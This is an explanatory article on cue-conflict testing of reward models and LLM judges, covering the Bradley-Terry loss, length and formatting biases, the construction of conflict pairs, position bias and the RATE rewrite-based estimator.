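# Cue-conflict tests for reward models and AI judges

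## What is a cue-conflict test, and why is ordinary accuracy not enough?

A cue-conflict test shows which features of an input a model's verdict depends on. The experimenter takes two features that usually point to the same answer, builds inputs in which they point to different answers, and records which one the verdict follows. The method comes from research on human perception. Researchers later applied it to image classifiers, and more recently to programs that grade the output of AI chatbots.

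Reward models and AI judges are supposed to grade *substance*, such as whether an answer is correct or does what the user asked. A *cue* is a surface feature, such as length, layout or tone, that a writer can change without changing the answer's quality. In a cue-conflict test, the model or judge has to choose between a better answer with little of the cue and a worse answer with a lot of it, for instance a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

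### Reward models and LLM judges

Programs that grade answers, or *evaluators*, come in two forms. Developers train a *reward model* on human or AI preferences to give answers numerical scores. An *LLM judge* is a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade answers.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the standard way to build a reward model. Hired labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each ranking gave pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The researchers then removed the final layer of a language model and trained the rest to output a single number instead of words.

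The training rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_c$ for the answer people chose and $y_r$ for the one they rejected. Then

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Read aloud: to get the probability that people prefer the chosen answer, subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's score and pass the difference through $\sigma$, a curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 2 points gives 88%. The Bradley-Terry loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible on average over all the pairs, is the negative logarithm of this probability:

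$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

The loss for a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher.

Only the gap between two scores matters. Adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, so a score of 4.5 means nothing without another score to compare it with. The formula includes people's choices but not their reasons. If people chose the longer answer in most of the training pairs, a model can usually reduce its loss by scoring longer answers higher, even if people chose those answers for other reasons.

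Developers use reward models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the *policy model* (the chatbot in training) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In *best-of-N selection*, the chatbot writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of such judges. It describes three ways to use one: ask which of two answers is better, ask for a score for a single answer, or add a reference solution for the judge to grade against. Developers use judges to rank chatbots on benchmarks and to produce preference data in place of human labelers. GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human preferences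 more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. The study also found that some judges preferred answers padded with repetition.

### What accuracy hides

The usual way to check an evaluator is to collect pairs of answers in which people already know the better one, and count how often the evaluator ranks it higher. Suppose a test set has 1,000 such pairs, and the correct answer is the longer one in 900 of them. A program that only counts words and picks the longer answer scores 90%, and so does a program that checks the facts but gets one pair in ten wrong. Adding more pairs of the same kind would still give both programs about the same score.

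That example is invented, but Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made a real comparison of this kind in *A Long Way to Go*. For three preference datasets, they compared the rule "the longer answer wins" with reward models trained on the same data.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Longer answer wins | Trained reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | human labels | 55.7% | 61.5% |
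| Stack | upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | generated automatically | 63.1% | 80% |

On WebGPT the trained model's accuracy is 61.5%, six points higher than the word count's. The model could have reached that figure by relying on length or by judging only the content of the answers, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone. To learn more, Singhal and colleagues measured how closely scores tracked length across eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT the correlation was 0.72.

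Those were small models from 2023, but cue and quality still overlap in newer data. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) examined which features of AI answers are associated with people's choices. After controlling for the prompt, the model and the position on the screen, the strongest association was with length, which the accompanying survey had not asked about. People may have had good reason to prefer longer answers, because a longer answer can contain more. But their choices give a reward model the same training signal whether they preferred the extra content or the length itself.

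Test sets have the problem too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, for surface features that correlate with the labels. On factual questions, the presence of headers in Markdown, a simple code for formatting text, helped to separate chosen from rejected answers. On mathematics questions, an opening phrase that sounded like a teacher's did the same. In the Focus subset, length and formatting were associated with *rejected* answers, so an evaluator that penalises long answers would score better there. The search involved no reward model, so it shows how much a shortcut could raise scores on the benchmark, but not whether any model uses one.

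Some of this comes from how people build benchmarks. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) observe in *RM-BENCH* that benchmark builders often save money by having a strong language model write the better answer and a weak one write the worse. Any stylistic habit peculiar to the strong model then correlates with quality, so an evaluator can score well by recognising which model wrote each answer.

Ordinary accuracy can even favour the wrong evaluator. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) reports an experiment on models that rate image quality, in which the prompt included an extra hint, such as a number. Throughout training, the hint tracked human quality ratings for some models and was unrelated to them for the controls. Each model was scored by the rank correlation between its ratings and people's, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On a test in which the hint still tracked quality, the models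 trained on the informative hint scored 0.026 to 0.069 higher than the controls. When the hint was reversed, the correlation fell from 0.881 and 0.878 to −0.027 and −0.011 for the two kinds of hint that stated quality outright, while the controls' correlation, about 0.82, changed by less than 0.01. Choosing by the ordinary test would therefore have meant choosing models whose ratings no longer agree with people's when the hint is wrong.

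### Aligned, neutral and conflict pairs

The remedy is to sort the test pairs by which answer has more of the cue and report accuracy separately for each group. In an *aligned pair*, the better answer has more of the cue. In a *conflict pair*, the worse answer has more of it. In a *neutral pair*, the two answers differ in substance but have the same amount of the cue.

Take the word counter and the fact checker from the invented example, and add an evaluator that gives some weight to correctness and some to length. With suitable numbers, all three score 90% on the original test set of 900 aligned and 100 conflict pairs:

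| Evaluator | Aligned | Neutral | Conflict | Original test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the cue (counts words) | 100% | 50% | 0% | 90% |
| Follows substance (errs on one pair in ten) | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixes the two | 95% | 80% | 45% | 90% |

It might seem that the conflict column would do on its own. It would not, for two reasons. An evaluator that always picks the *shorter* answer gets every conflict pair right, and would come out as a model of integrity; only the aligned pairs, all of which it gets wrong, give it away. And a score of 45% on conflict pairs could come from an evaluator that sees the error and lets length outweigh it, or from one that cannot see the error at all and is more or less guessing. Neutral pairs separate these cases. (How to turn such patterns into a number for the weight of the cue is a matter of its own.)

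RM-Bench contains right and wrong answers in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown) and compares every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer. Its "Easy" comparisons are aligned pairs, its "Normal" comparisons are neutral pairs, and its "Hard" comparisons are conflict pairs.

An example from Liu and colleagues shows why the neutral comparison matters. A 2024 reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the answer false but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false answer raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of being preferred to the short false one and a 45.5% chance against the long false one. The two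 short answers are the neutral pair, and their scores differ by only 0.01 points, so the extra clause had to offset only a tiny advantage for correctness.

*DynaCF* (2026) starts with a pair of answers that a person has already labelled and rewrites the chosen one to remove its formatting, wordiness or tone while keeping its content. It leaves the rejected answer unchanged. If the rejected answer now scores higher, the reward model's preference has flipped even though neither answer's content changed.

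### Origins in vision and language

In psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, researchers give an observer two cues to the same quantity, make the cues disagree slightly, and infer the weight of each cue from the observer's answer. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) applies the same procedure to current models that take both images and text.

The best-known cue-conflict test of neural networks is in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time, recognised objects about as well as people, and many researchers assumed that they relied on shape, as people do. Some results suggested that they used surface texture instead. Both explanations predict the same answer on an ordinary photograph, because a cat has both the outline and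 the fur of a cat.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They took 160 photographs of objects in 16 categories and 48 pictures of textures, and used an algorithm called style transfer to lay the texture of one category over the shape of another. They used only source pictures that all four networks under test had classified correctly, so any network that missed the cat in the conflict image had already recognised it in the original photograph. People saw the same images, with instructions that mentioned neither shape nor texture.

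To summarise the answers they counted how often the response named the shape category and how often it named the texture category, and left out responses that named neither:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape choices}}{\text{shape choices} + \text{texture choices}}$$

Shape bias was 95.9% for people, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. People still saw a cat in the picture, while most of the networks usually classified it as an elephant. The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on images whose original textures they had replaced with the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object. Its shape bias rose from 22% to 81%. The same architecture could evidently learn to rely on either shape or texture, and texture had been enough to classify the ordinary training images.

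The test became standard in the field, but Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize both the images and the ratio in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. Using a different method, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) conclude in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still finds, on a newer conflict set, that standard vision networks rely mostly on texture, and that language guidance during training makes them rely more on shape.

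Language researchers did something similar soon after the image test, using natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". A program could get this right by understanding the passive, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) pointed out that a program using the word-matching shortcut would also wrongly answer yes when the first sentence is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a large training set for the task, they counted 2,158 cases that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. The shortcut is therefore right in 89% of the cases where it applies, much like the word counter in the invented example.

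The HANS test set covers three such shortcuts, which apply when all the words in the second sentence appear in the first, when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, or when it is a complete grammatical part of the first. For each shortcut, templates generated 10,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of them (the aligned pairs) and the wrong answer for the other half (the conflict pairs). Four models that did well on MNLI's own test got nearly all the aligned pairs right, but most of their accuracies on the conflict pairs were below 10%, where guessing would give 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 84% on MNLI and 0% on conflict pairs that swap subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS fairly hard, with 76% accuracy, but they did equally well on both halves, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' gap between the two halves.

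The models were able to learn the task. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs of the HANS type to the training data, most of the models did very well on HANS. But in one run they left out the passive sentences for which the right answer is "yes" and kept those for which it is "no". BERT then got none of the omitted kind right, probably because it had learned that a passive sentence means "no".

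## How do you build a pair in which only the cue and the quality disagree?

The two answers in a conflict pair should differ only in substance and in the cue. Most of the work is in keeping everything else the same. If the cue is length and the longer answer also has better spelling or an extra fact, a judge may prefer it for that reason, and the experimenter will record a preference for length.

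The question "What is the freezing point of water in Fahrenheit?" can illustrate the whole procedure. The correct answer is 32 degrees. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) uses this question to test surface edits on a panel of LLM judges.

### A right and a wrong answer from the same writer

The first step is to label the quality of the answers in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming tasks that already came with a way of checking the answer. It avoids labels from crowd workers because, on hard questions, they may favour the answer that sounds plausible or is simply longer, and labels chosen that way would already reflect the cue.

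The automatic checker that Tan and colleagues used to compare answers with a key marked some correct answers wrong because their format was unexpected, so a judge could have picked the "right" answer by its layout. To fix this, they had a second model grade every solution regardless of format, and discarded the answers on which it disagreed with the checker. The finished benchmark has 350 pairs.

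It also helps to test a quality that the cue can't change. For some of its bias tests, *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), the paper behind a collection called CALM, had a language model write two correct and complete answers of about equal length, one of them less clear and coherent. One test then rewrites an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, re-ran the tests on current judges and pointed out that an emotional rewrite also affects clarity, so it may change the quality that makes one answer better. Tone doesn't affect whether a stated temperature is correct, but the wording still matters. "The freezing point of water is 0 degrees Fahrenheit" is false, while "Water freezes at 0 degrees Fahrenheit" can be read as true, because water at that temperature does turn to ice.

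Both answers should come from the same model, so that a judge can't choose by the writer's style. Tan and colleagues add that a weaker model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, and that judges often favour their own writing. They therefore sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o and kept the questions it had answered both correctly and incorrectly at least once. These pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o to judge, however. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) includes pairs from one model and pairs from two, the latter to test whether a judge can cope with differences in style.

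Sampling only works on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. A current model will almost never miss the freezing point of water, so someone has to plant the error. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) first collects a model's own answer to the question, then has GPT-4.1 rewrite the right and wrong answers from the dataset to match that model's phrasing and formatting, including the bold type.

A planted error must not contradict the rest of the text. The answer that Shin and Sala start from goes on to explain that water's freezing and boiling points lie 180 degrees apart, at 32 and 212. Changing only the first "32" to "0" makes the answer contradict itself, and changing both makes the subtraction wrong. In either case, a judge could find the mistake without knowing anything about water. It is safer to drop the explanation and keep a single sentence.

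### Adding the cue

Mechanical edits isolate the cue best. Shin and Sala put a quotation marker in front of every line, or wrap the whole answer in a pair of tags, and a program confirms that the text itself is unchanged. Templates isolate the cue nearly as well by adding a fixed phrase and leaving the rest of the answer alone. On the water question, they placed the line "Source: a university reference handbook" above an otherwise identical answer. A template can also put a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" or a sentence of padding in front of an answer.

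Other cues depend on what the answer says. Nobody can paste on an angry tone or a layer of jargon, so a language model has to rewrite the text, and the experimenter needs some way to catch rewrites that change too much. Shin and Sala reject any rewrite that alters a number, changes how many negations there are or adds a web address. They also set limits on length and on shared vocabulary. The measure for vocabulary is Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that both texts contain divided by the number that at least one of them contains. The limits vary with the cue:

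| Cue the rewrite adds | Minimum word overlap | Length relative to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbosity | 0.60 | 1.15 to 2.00 |
| Hedging | 0.70 | 0.95 to 1.40 |
| Authoritative tone | 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.50 |
| Informality | 0.60 | 0.80 to 1.30 |

On a dataset of research papers, the model's rewrites failed the number check, so only mechanical edits remained. Shin and Sala say that passing the checks doesn't guarantee that the label is still correct. For example, a rewrite that changed "Fahrenheit" to "Celsius" would make the answer false while keeping every number, every negation and most of the words.

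Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, vary length and content separately. To change length while keeping the meaning constant, they insert filler, redundant phrases or repeated sentences, then use a classifier to filter out versions whose meaning has shifted. To change content while keeping the length constant, they remove a detail or substitute different information. They sort lengths into five bands and treat two answers in the same band as equally long, which is a loose but practical standard.

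### The full set of answers

For the water question a template will do. The padding sentence mentions neither water nor temperature, and the same sentence goes on the right and the wrong answer:

| | Short (9 words) | Long (31 words) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Right** | The freezing point of water is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. | The freezing point of water is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. This is a question that many people ask, and it is useful to have the answer ready when the subject comes up. |
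| **Wrong** | The freezing point of water is 0 degrees Fahrenheit. | The freezing point of water is 0 degrees Fahrenheit. This is a question that many people ask, and it is useful to have the answer ready when the subject comes up. |

Four answers make six pairs:

| Pair | What differs | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right short, wrong long | substance and length, in opposite directions | conflict |
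| Right long, wrong short | substance and length, in the same direction | aligned |
| Right short, wrong short | substance | neutral |
| Right long, wrong long | substance | neutral |
| Right short, right long | length | cue alone |
| Wrong short, wrong long | length | cue alone |

RM-Bench is a larger grid of the same design. A reward model only has to score four texts, and subtracting those scores gives all six comparisons, but an LLM judge that compares answers in pairs needs a separate request for each comparison.

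The aligned pairs catch judges that penalize the cue. CALM pads the worse answer, and its examples also put fake citations there. Lukassen and colleagues put citations on either answer and tested, among others, eight *typed decision models*, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. With an invented citation on the worse answer, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. With the citation on the better answer, it fell to 41%. These models penalized the citations, which could not have been detected from conflict pairs alone.

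The set should also include a placebo, a paraphrase that leaves the cue unchanged. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer to 14.1%, a difference well within chance. The first result alone would have looked like evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues recommend a paraphrase that alters about as large a share of the words as the edit under test, because a bigger edit can be expected to change the output more. They studied models that answer questions, but their argument also applies to reward models and judges.

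For the water question, a placebo could read "Water has a freezing point of 32 degrees Fahrenheit". That edit is too small to match 22 words of padding, so it would be wise to also test whether several different padding sentences have the same effect. If the cue is a label, the placebo can be another label. CALM has notes that give an assistant's identity, such as refugee or woman, and Lukassen and colleagues added "software engineer" as a control. The typed decision models changed about as many verdicts for the control as for the other identities.

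### What people have to check

Human readers confirm that the right answer is still right and the wrong one still wrong after the edit, and that a person can notice both the error and the cue. If readers miss the error, an evaluator's failure to catch it is weak evidence that the cue swayed the evaluator. The pair may hardly be a conflict if readers miss the cue. Both checks take seconds on the water question. Most readers couldn't do the first check on a JudgeBench mathematics problem, so the label has to come from the answer key and readers can only check the cue.

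Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per cue and took the majority. They asked people which answer they preferred, so the votes show whether people like the cue too. If readers consistently prefer the padded version, the extra text may be more than padding. But the votes don't show whether the two answers have the same content, so a careful study would ask people about both preference and content.

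It is less clear how far to trust a majority vote. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a study of fact-checking systems, annotators agreed that rewriting seldom changes the meaning of a claim but disagreed about which claims it had changed. So a low overall rate of changed meaning may give little help in finding the bad pairs, which are likely to be those with two-to-one votes. It makes sense to report pairs with split votes separately or leave them out.

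Lukassen and colleagues skipped this step, adding no human judgments to the checks reported with CALM. In their emotional-tone test, some rewrites reversed the verdict of almost every LLM judge and others of almost none. Differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation. Those items may be hard for any judge, or the rewrites, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote, may have damaged more than the tone. Lukassen and colleagues note that only human judgments of the same items could distinguish between the two explanations.

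### Showing each pair in both orders

Some LLM judges that compare two answers favour the one in a particular position, regardless of which answer is there. CALM's data always put the better answer first, so a judge that tended to choose the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order before running the tests. In a cue-conflict test, a fixed order can make a judge look better or worse than it is. If the long wrong answer always comes second, for example, a preference for second place looks exactly like a preference for length.

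Judges vary a great deal in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small models judge 1,120 pairs in both orders. The two verdicts differed in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for the older Llama 3 8B. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of wins for one position departs from one half, and found values from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 comparisons of summaries. It chose the second answer both times in 794 of them and the first answer both times in one.

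The newest LLM judges show little position bias. Lukassen and colleagues counted how many more verdicts changed when they swapped the order than when they sent the same prompt again. The excess was 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 in 100 for five LLM judges from 2026. All eight typed decision models still showed a position bias, with an excess of up to 24 in 100, even though every prompt told them to ignore the order.

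Conflict pairs probably need the swap more than other pairs do. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six judges which of two school texts was easier to understand, and found that order mattered mostly when human ratings of the two texts were close. GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict after a swap in 66% of the closest pairs and 96% of the most distant. If a judge weighs both correctness and length, these favor different answers in a conflict pair, so the judge may rate the answers nearly equally and a slight preference for one position can decide the verdict. In the aligned pair, both favor the same answer, so the gap is wide and the same preference is less likely to change the verdict.

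The verdicts from the two orders can be combined in several ways. Tan and colleagues accept a verdict if the judge gives it twice, or once together with a tie, and count everything else as an error. That is reasonable for an accuracy score, but in a cue-conflict test it doesn't distinguish a judge that picked the long wrong answer twice from one that picked whichever answer came second. It is better to record three outcomes: the right answer both times, the cue both times, or a verdict that changed with the order. If the judge returns probabilities, averaging them across the two orders cancels a constant preference for one position. A reward model that scores each answer separately doesn't need this step, because its input has no answer order.

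The six pairs on the water question thus become twelve requests to an LLM judge, before placebos and repeats.

### What else a rewrite changes

Rewrites are harder to control than a padding sentence that is the same in every pair, because each rewrite is new and a language model asked to change one thing tends to change others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) says that ideal counterfactual texts can't be obtained and that a model's rewrites only approximate them.

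Published examples show that padding can change more than an answer's length. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate padding with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds jogging and cycling, a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol, so a reader could well find it more informative. CALM's illustration, as Lukassen and colleagues reproduce it, begins "As we all know", which makes the answer both longer and more assured.

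In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found the same with GPT-4o, which they told to change one attribute and nothing else. It nearly always corrected typos too, and it sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it. One original text asked the user what "task rabbit" meant, and the "more positive" version explained that Task Rabbit is a service for finding help with odd jobs. The reward model's score rose from 0.077 to 0.108, but the more positive tone is unlikely to be the only cause.

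If rewriting a text also tends to improve it, adding a feature should raise the score more often than removing one lowers it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to guess which features a reward model likes, then tested each guess by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Adding worked more often than removing in 17 of 18 combinations of guessing model and reward model, for example 65% versus 59% of the time in one combination. Improvement from rewriting would explain the gap, but so might the fact that the two edits started from different answers.

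### RATE: comparing a rewrite with its own rewrite

RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method from Reber and colleagues, allows for rewrites that change more than the cue. It rewrites the text to change the cue, then rewrites the result to change the cue back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Side effects of rewriting, such as corrected spelling, then appear in both texts.

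Here is the water answer with two typing errors and invented scores. Suppose the errors cost 2 points and the padding earns half a point:

| Text | Instruction | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The freezing piont of water is 32 degrees Farenheit. | (original) | 1.0 |
| The freezing point of water is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. This is a question that many people ask, and it is useful to have the answer ready when the subject comes up. | make it longer | 3.5 |
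| The freezing point of water is 32 degrees Fahrenheit. | make it shorter | 3.0 |

Comparing the first two rows gives a length effect of 2.5 points, but most of that difference comes from spelling. Comparing the last two rows gives the correct length effect, 0.5 points.

In general, let $w=1$ mean that an answer has the cue and $w=0$ that it doesn't, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be the text that comes back when a model rewrites $y$ to have cue value $w$. With $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the contribution of answer $i$ is

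$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big) - r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 1\\[4pt] r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1)\big) - r\big(x_i,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,1),0)\big) & \text{if } w_i = 0\end{cases}$$

and the estimated effect of the cue is the average over all $n$ answers:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

The top line is for answers that start out long, which are shortened and then lengthened again. The bottom line is for answers that start out short, like the one about water. Both lines subtract the score of the version without the cue from the score of the version with it. One can also average the two groups separately. The results may differ, because removing a feature from answers that have it can change the score by a different amount than adding it to answers that lack it.

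Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average and converges to the true effect as the sample grows, under two assumptions (plus technical conditions, such as bounded scores and independently sampled answers).

**The rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite.** GPT-4o may fix typos, but it must be no more likely to do so when it lengthens than when it shortens. To see what happens otherwise, let $\tau$ be the true effect, and let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the average number of points that come from side effects when the model adds the cue and when it removes it. RATE then returns

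$$\tau + e_1 - e_0$$

If the side effects are equal, they cancel. If lengthening an answer adds facts and shortening it again removes them, $e_1$ is larger than $e_0$, and RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes the effect of those facts. A bigger sample won't help, because the error is the same in every pair. This problem is hard to avoid with length, since the natural way to make an answer longer is to say more.

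Less obviously, the same assumption also requires the second rewrite to have the same side effects as the first. Suppose each pass polishes the text a little more. The estimate of the cue's effect then comes out too low for answers that began without the cue, because the plain version gets the extra polish, and too high for answers that began with it. In a balanced dataset the two errors offset each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues adapted RATE to build their pairs, but they always add the cue first and remove it second, so the plain answer always has the additional pass. Any further polish would therefore make their figures understate the cue's effect.

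**The side effects add to the score independently of the cue.** The score must be the sum of two parts, one that depends on the cue and on features the rewriter never touches, and one that depends on the side effects. Suppose a reward model gives half a point for padding in a well-spelled answer and nothing for it in a misspelled one. If half the originals have spelling mistakes, the true average effect is 0.25. RATE corrects the spelling in every text first, so its estimate is 0.5. It measures the cue's effect in prose like the rewriter's. This matters little if the evaluator will mainly grade chatbots, which also rarely misspell words.

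The theorem shows that these conditions are sufficient for rewrites to give a correct answer. Reber and colleagues don't claim that the conditions hold for every cue.

### Testing RATE against a known answer

To check the method, they needed an effect whose size they already knew. They measured how much a reward model's score for an IMDB film review depends on whether the review starts with a vowel, which should be close to zero. Then they added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and raised the share of misspelled words step by step.

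One of these reviews began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. Rewriting it to start with a consonant raised the score to −5.6, and rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. The vowel appears to lower the score by 2 points if we compare the original with the first rewrite, but appears to have no effect if we compare the two rewrites.

The averages showed the same pattern. As the typos increased, the estimated penalty for vowels grew under both the plain comparison (mean score of vowel reviews minus mean score of the others) and the single-rewrite method. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout.

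In a second test, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose score should depend on whether a review is positive and not on its length. They resampled the reviews until, at the extreme, every positive review was long and every negative one short. The plain comparison's estimate of the effect of length closely followed this correlation. The estimate from a single rewrite was close to zero but drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while RATE's hardly changed. These tests show that RATE removes the kinds of contamination the experimenters introduced. Neither test introduced the extra facts a model adds when asked for a longer answer, so they can't show that RATE removes those.

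Reber and colleagues then compared the two methods on leading reward models from 2023 and 2024. The plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller ones for sentiment. One model, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, including length bias. The plain comparison showed good progress, but RATE showed a smaller improvement and indicated that the model may have started to penalise complexity.

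They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement, but they don't show that reward models are free of it. The naive comparison sets long answers against *different* short answers, and in many datasets the long ones are better, so we should expect it to exaggerate the bias somewhat, whether or not the reward model also favours length itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who built their pairs with rewrites of rewrites, still found that newer evaluators preferred the wordier version in 60.1% of cases.

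### Templates, rewrites, sampling or writing by hand

No way of making the cue is best on every count:

| Method | Purity | Naturalness | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule or template | high; a program can confirm that the rest of the text is unchanged | low; the cue often looks pasted on | almost none |
| Rewriting by a model | uncertain; spelling, tone and facts may change too | fairly high | low |
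| Sampling existing answers | low; whatever usually accompanies the cue comes with it | highest | many answers for each usable pair |
| Writing by hand | as good as the writer's care | high | the writer's and checker's time |

Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or a quarter of a cent per review. At that price, having people check the rewrites costs far more than producing them.

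Templates isolate the cue cleanly, but a judge may react to the oddness of a stock sentence or may have learned to discount it. The result then holds for the template, not for padding in general. Sampled answers don't have this problem, but on their own they don't separate the cue from quality, which is the purpose of the test. Writing answers by hand suits errors that have to be designed carefully, such as a fluent answer to a slightly different question, and builders can combine it with adversarial filtering, as in the instruction-following benchmark LLMBar.

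A sensible design for length starts by padding answers with a template sentence, then repeats the test with rewritten answers. If both shift the verdict by similar amounts, length is the most likely common cause. If only the rewrites shift it, the next step is to check what the rewriter added.

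## How do verdicts on conflict pairs become a measure of reliance?

Measuring how much an evaluator relies on the cue requires combining its accuracy on conflict pairs with its accuracy on neutral pairs. Converting both accuracies to log-odds puts the effects of the cue and substance on one scale.

### The measures in use

The simplest measure of reliance is the *drop*, which is accuracy on neutral pairs minus accuracy on conflict pairs. A judge that guesses has no drop, while one that detects every error but still picks the longer answer in half the conflict pairs falls from 100% to 50%. The drop is a poor way to compare evaluators of different ability, because the same cue may lower accuracy by three points for an evaluator that gets nearly everything right and by thirty for a weaker one.

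A different approach is to count the verdicts that change when the cue appears. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) calls this the *verdict switch rate*. If $C \to I$ is the percentage of verdicts that go from correct to incorrect, and $I \to C$ the percentage that go the other way, then

$$\text{switch rate} = (C \to I) + (I \to C), \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = (I \to C) - (C \to I)$$

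One of the judges in that study, the older Llama 3 70B, judged whether each of 153 wrong answers was right or wrong. Adding confident phrases to the answers changed 3.3% of its verdicts from correct to incorrect and 2.0% from incorrect to correct. The switch rate was therefore 5.3%, but accuracy fell by only 1.3 points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A report should give both figures, since the switch rate includes the changes that cancel out but doesn't show whether verdicts became more or less accurate.

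Studies sometimes use similar names for different measures. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports a "bias sensitivity rate", the share of originally correct verdicts that turn wrong, which leaves out verdicts that the cue corrects. *The Silent Judge* (2025) uses the abbreviation VSR, as the 2024 study does, but for a signed quantity. It measures how much more often the judge picks the first answer when the labels on the two answers are one way round than when they are swapped. A VSR of zero therefore means that no verdict changed in the 2024 study, but that the judge had no net preference for either label in *The Silent Judge*.

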